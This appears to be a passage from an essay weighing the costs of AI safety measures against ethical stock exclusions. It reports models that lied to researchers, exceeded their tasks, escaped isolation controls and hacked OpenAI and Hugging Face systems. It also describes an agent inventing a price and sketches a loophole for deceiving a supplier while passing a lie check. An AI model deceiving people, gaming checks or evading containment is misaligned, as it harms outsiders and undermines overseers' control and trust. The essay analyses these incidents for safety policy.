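OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled that release after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Japan Today). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI released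 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The performance lost to a delay depends on how fast models are improving. If a safety requirement delays every release by d months, and the company's models gain g points a month on some test, its customers always have a model that is g × d points worse than they would have had without the delay. The table compares this loss with a one-point loss from safety training, using assumed rates of improvement.

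| Improvement per month | Points lost if every release is a month late | Delay as costly as losing one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.25 | 4 months |
| 1 point | 1 | 1 month |
| 3 points | 3 | 10 days |
| 6 points | 6 | 5 days |

If a developer can make a model equally safe by either delaying its release a month or giving up a point of capability, the developer should delay when models are improving slowly, but give up the point when they are gaining 3 points a month.

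A single delay is a smaller loss than this, because its effect ends when the next model arrives. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 Astra in November anyway, its customers went without GPT-6.1's improvements for a month or two at most. If fixing the problems also delayed GPT-6.2, the loss was larger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards from training through deployment, including alignment tests. OpenAI could hold back any later model that does badly on such tests, so delays may recur.

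OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned run until August 28, when, according to OpenAI, the run met new safety and security requirements. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that computing "moved rather than stopped" during the earlier restrictions, so the loss was the difference in value between the paused work and whatever replaced it. Similarly, a fund that excludes stocks loses only the difference between their returns and those of their substitutes.

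An AI developer earns nothing from customers on a new model until it has finished checking the model. Ethical investors rarely have to wait like this. Norway's fund kept its shares in a company while the Council on Ethics investigated, so a slow investigation delayed the exclusion and cost the fund nothing.

### Customers who can leave

The people of Norway bear the oil fund's loss of 0.03 percentage points a year, and they cannot move their share to a manager with fewer ethical constraints. Clients can leave a commercial fund that lags, but a gap that small is hard for them to notice. An AI developer's customers can compare two models in an afternoon and switch to the better one. A small difference in quality can then cause a large difference in revenue, and so in the money available to develop the next model.

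Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 2 instead of 3. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes similar pressure on companies and countries. The employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for jointly slowing AI development.

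Stock boycotts also reward investors who don't join, but the reward is limited. In the earlier example, a boycott by investors with half of all wealth raised the excluded sector's return by only 0.15 points a year. Each extra share also added to the remaining investors' risk, which discouraged them from buying many more. By contrast, an AI developer that wins customers from a careful rival spreads its training costs over more sales, which can encourage it to expand further, at least until it runs out of computing capacity.

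Competition can weaken the rules that constrain AI. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Under such a clause, the least careful developer can influence how careful the others are. No fund in the earlier sections had a rule that let it buy tobacco shares if a rival did.

OpenAI slowed part of its training in the summer of 2026, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These events don't fit the simplest version of the dilemma, in which nobody slows down alone. The break-in at Hugging Face had probably reduced what OpenAI stood to gain by rushing, since another incident could have driven away customers and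 brought stricter regulation. But a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

Shared safety standards would reduce the advantage of being careless. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for such standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. They also defend competition, which they say gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies can follow a common safety rule and still compete on everything else. But the rule only works if the companies and countries that gain most by ignoring it also comply.

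### When safety wins customers

Safety work sometimes earns money, and supporters of this approach call such work an alignment windfall. Training on human preferences is the standard example. It made models less likely to give harmful answers and turned programs that only continued a text into assistants people would pay for. A company that sells a research assistant to scientists has a similar incentive, because its customers risk their reputations on the answers. Making the system show its sources and steps improves the product and makes its errors easier to catch. A good safety record can also help a company hire researchers who have several offers.

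On this view, part of what looks like an alignment tax is ordinary quality control. A business would hesitate to give an agent access to its email and bank accounts if the agent deceives people and exceeds its instructions, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October might have lost OpenAI customers. Norway's conduct exclusions slightly raised the fund's return, which may be a similar benefit of quality control.

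The argument is strongest when the customer is the person at risk. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't lie to them, but they may prefer one that lies to their suppliers. In the vending simulation, the machine's owner would have kept the money that Opus 5.5 saved by inventing a price. Hugging Face was also a bystander and had no contract through which it could have paid for a safer model. Customers may also be unable to tell a safe model from one that only seems safe, and then a careful developer can't charge more for its work. Regulators can change this by making developers pay for damage to outsiders or publish comparable test results.

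Companies also have to find the safety work that would be profitable. A startup that plans only a few months ahead will miss work that pays off in two years, and a company that discovers a profitable method may keep it secret. Researchers who publish profitable safety methods can therefore make AI safer without persuading anyone to accept a loss.

### Satisfying the letter of a constraint

An optimizer searches for the best option its rules allow, and that option is often close to the limit of what they allow. If a rule captures its purpose imperfectly, it can then fail to serve that purpose even if the optimizer never breaks it.

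Norway's coal rule had this problem until 2019, when the fund added absolute limits to its threshold of 30 percent of revenue from coal. Under the threshold alone, a fund has to sell a company with $1 billion in revenue, 90 percent of it from coal, but can keep one with $50 billion in revenue, 20 percent of it from coal, although the second earns 11 times as much from coal. Most of Europe's Article 8 funds leave a similar gap by excluding makers of landmines and cluster bombs but not makers of ordinary arms. Pedersen and colleagues found that a governance screen can even leave an investor with a worse governance score.

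Looking for substitutes for excluded stocks makes a fund more likely to finance the activity it meant to avoid. If a fund may not own oil producers but sets its software to match their returns, the software will favour companies whose profits also depend on the oil price, such as pipeline operators and makers of drilling equipment. The fund recovers most of the lost performance by financing much the same activity.

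AI researchers study this problem as reward misspecification, training an agent on a score that only partly captures what its designers want. Canale reviews research in which more capable agents often got higher scores than weaker ones while doing worse at what the designers wanted. Canale also describes a theorem that, for any two scores, some change in behavior raises one and lowers the other, unless the pair is trivial, for example because one score never changes. So a designer cannot expect to find an imperfect score that is safe however hard an agent pursues it.

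A fund that picks companies by a flawed rating does less damage than an AI agent that optimizes a flawed measure, because the agent can create the misleading evidence itself. If errors make up 46 percent of the variation in ratings, as the average correlation between vendors suggests, a portfolio that scores 2 points above average holds companies whose true conduct is about 1.1 points above average. For a portfolio that scores 3 points above average, the figure is about 1.6. The gap between rating and conduct widens, but conduct still improves, because the fund is only choosing among companies and the errors are assumed to be random.

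In the vending simulation, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure or clearly made one up. An agent trained to pass this test could ask a wholesaler for a special price on a single case of soda, then quote that price to its supplier as if it applied to large orders. The agent would pass because every statement in its emails matched its records, even though it had deceived the supplier.

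More capable agents do not always exploit a check more. Canale also cites a study of Llama models overseen by a lie detector that caught 99 percent of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent in one with 405 billion. This trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80 percent of lies, so the check's quality may matter as much as the agent's ability.

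Loopholes also lead researchers to underestimate what a constraint costs. An agent that stops telling outright lies but misleads suppliers in other ways will earn almost as much as before, and a researcher who compares its profits before and after will conclude that honesty costs little. Before accepting a low estimate, researchers need to check that the rule has stopped the behavior it was meant to prevent.

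### The harm that performance figures leave out

Norway's exclusions cost its fund 0.03 points a year, but that figure does not measure their benefits. The fund does not count injuries from weapons or damage from coal, and it would be hard to show that the exclusions reduced either, since other investors bought the shares and the companies mostly carried on as before. But the rules were meant to keep Norway from being complicit in harm, and people who share that aim may think the exclusions worthwhile even if they prevent none.

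A constraint on an AI system can prevent harm more directly than a stock exclusion can, because it acts on the system that would cause the harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests that reduced its models' safeguards to reveal the full extent of their hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. A comparison of models with and without safeguards would count the reduced hacking ability as a loss of capability but leave out the break-ins.

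Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on running agents, and monitoring adds 20 percent, or $20 million. If a serious incident would cause $500 million of damage, monitoring is worth its cost when it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by more than 4 percentage points (20 ÷ 500). If the developer would bear only $100 million of that damage and outsiders the rest, monitoring saves the developer money only when it lowers the chance by more than 20 points. A 10-point reduction would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer would lose $10 million by monitoring.
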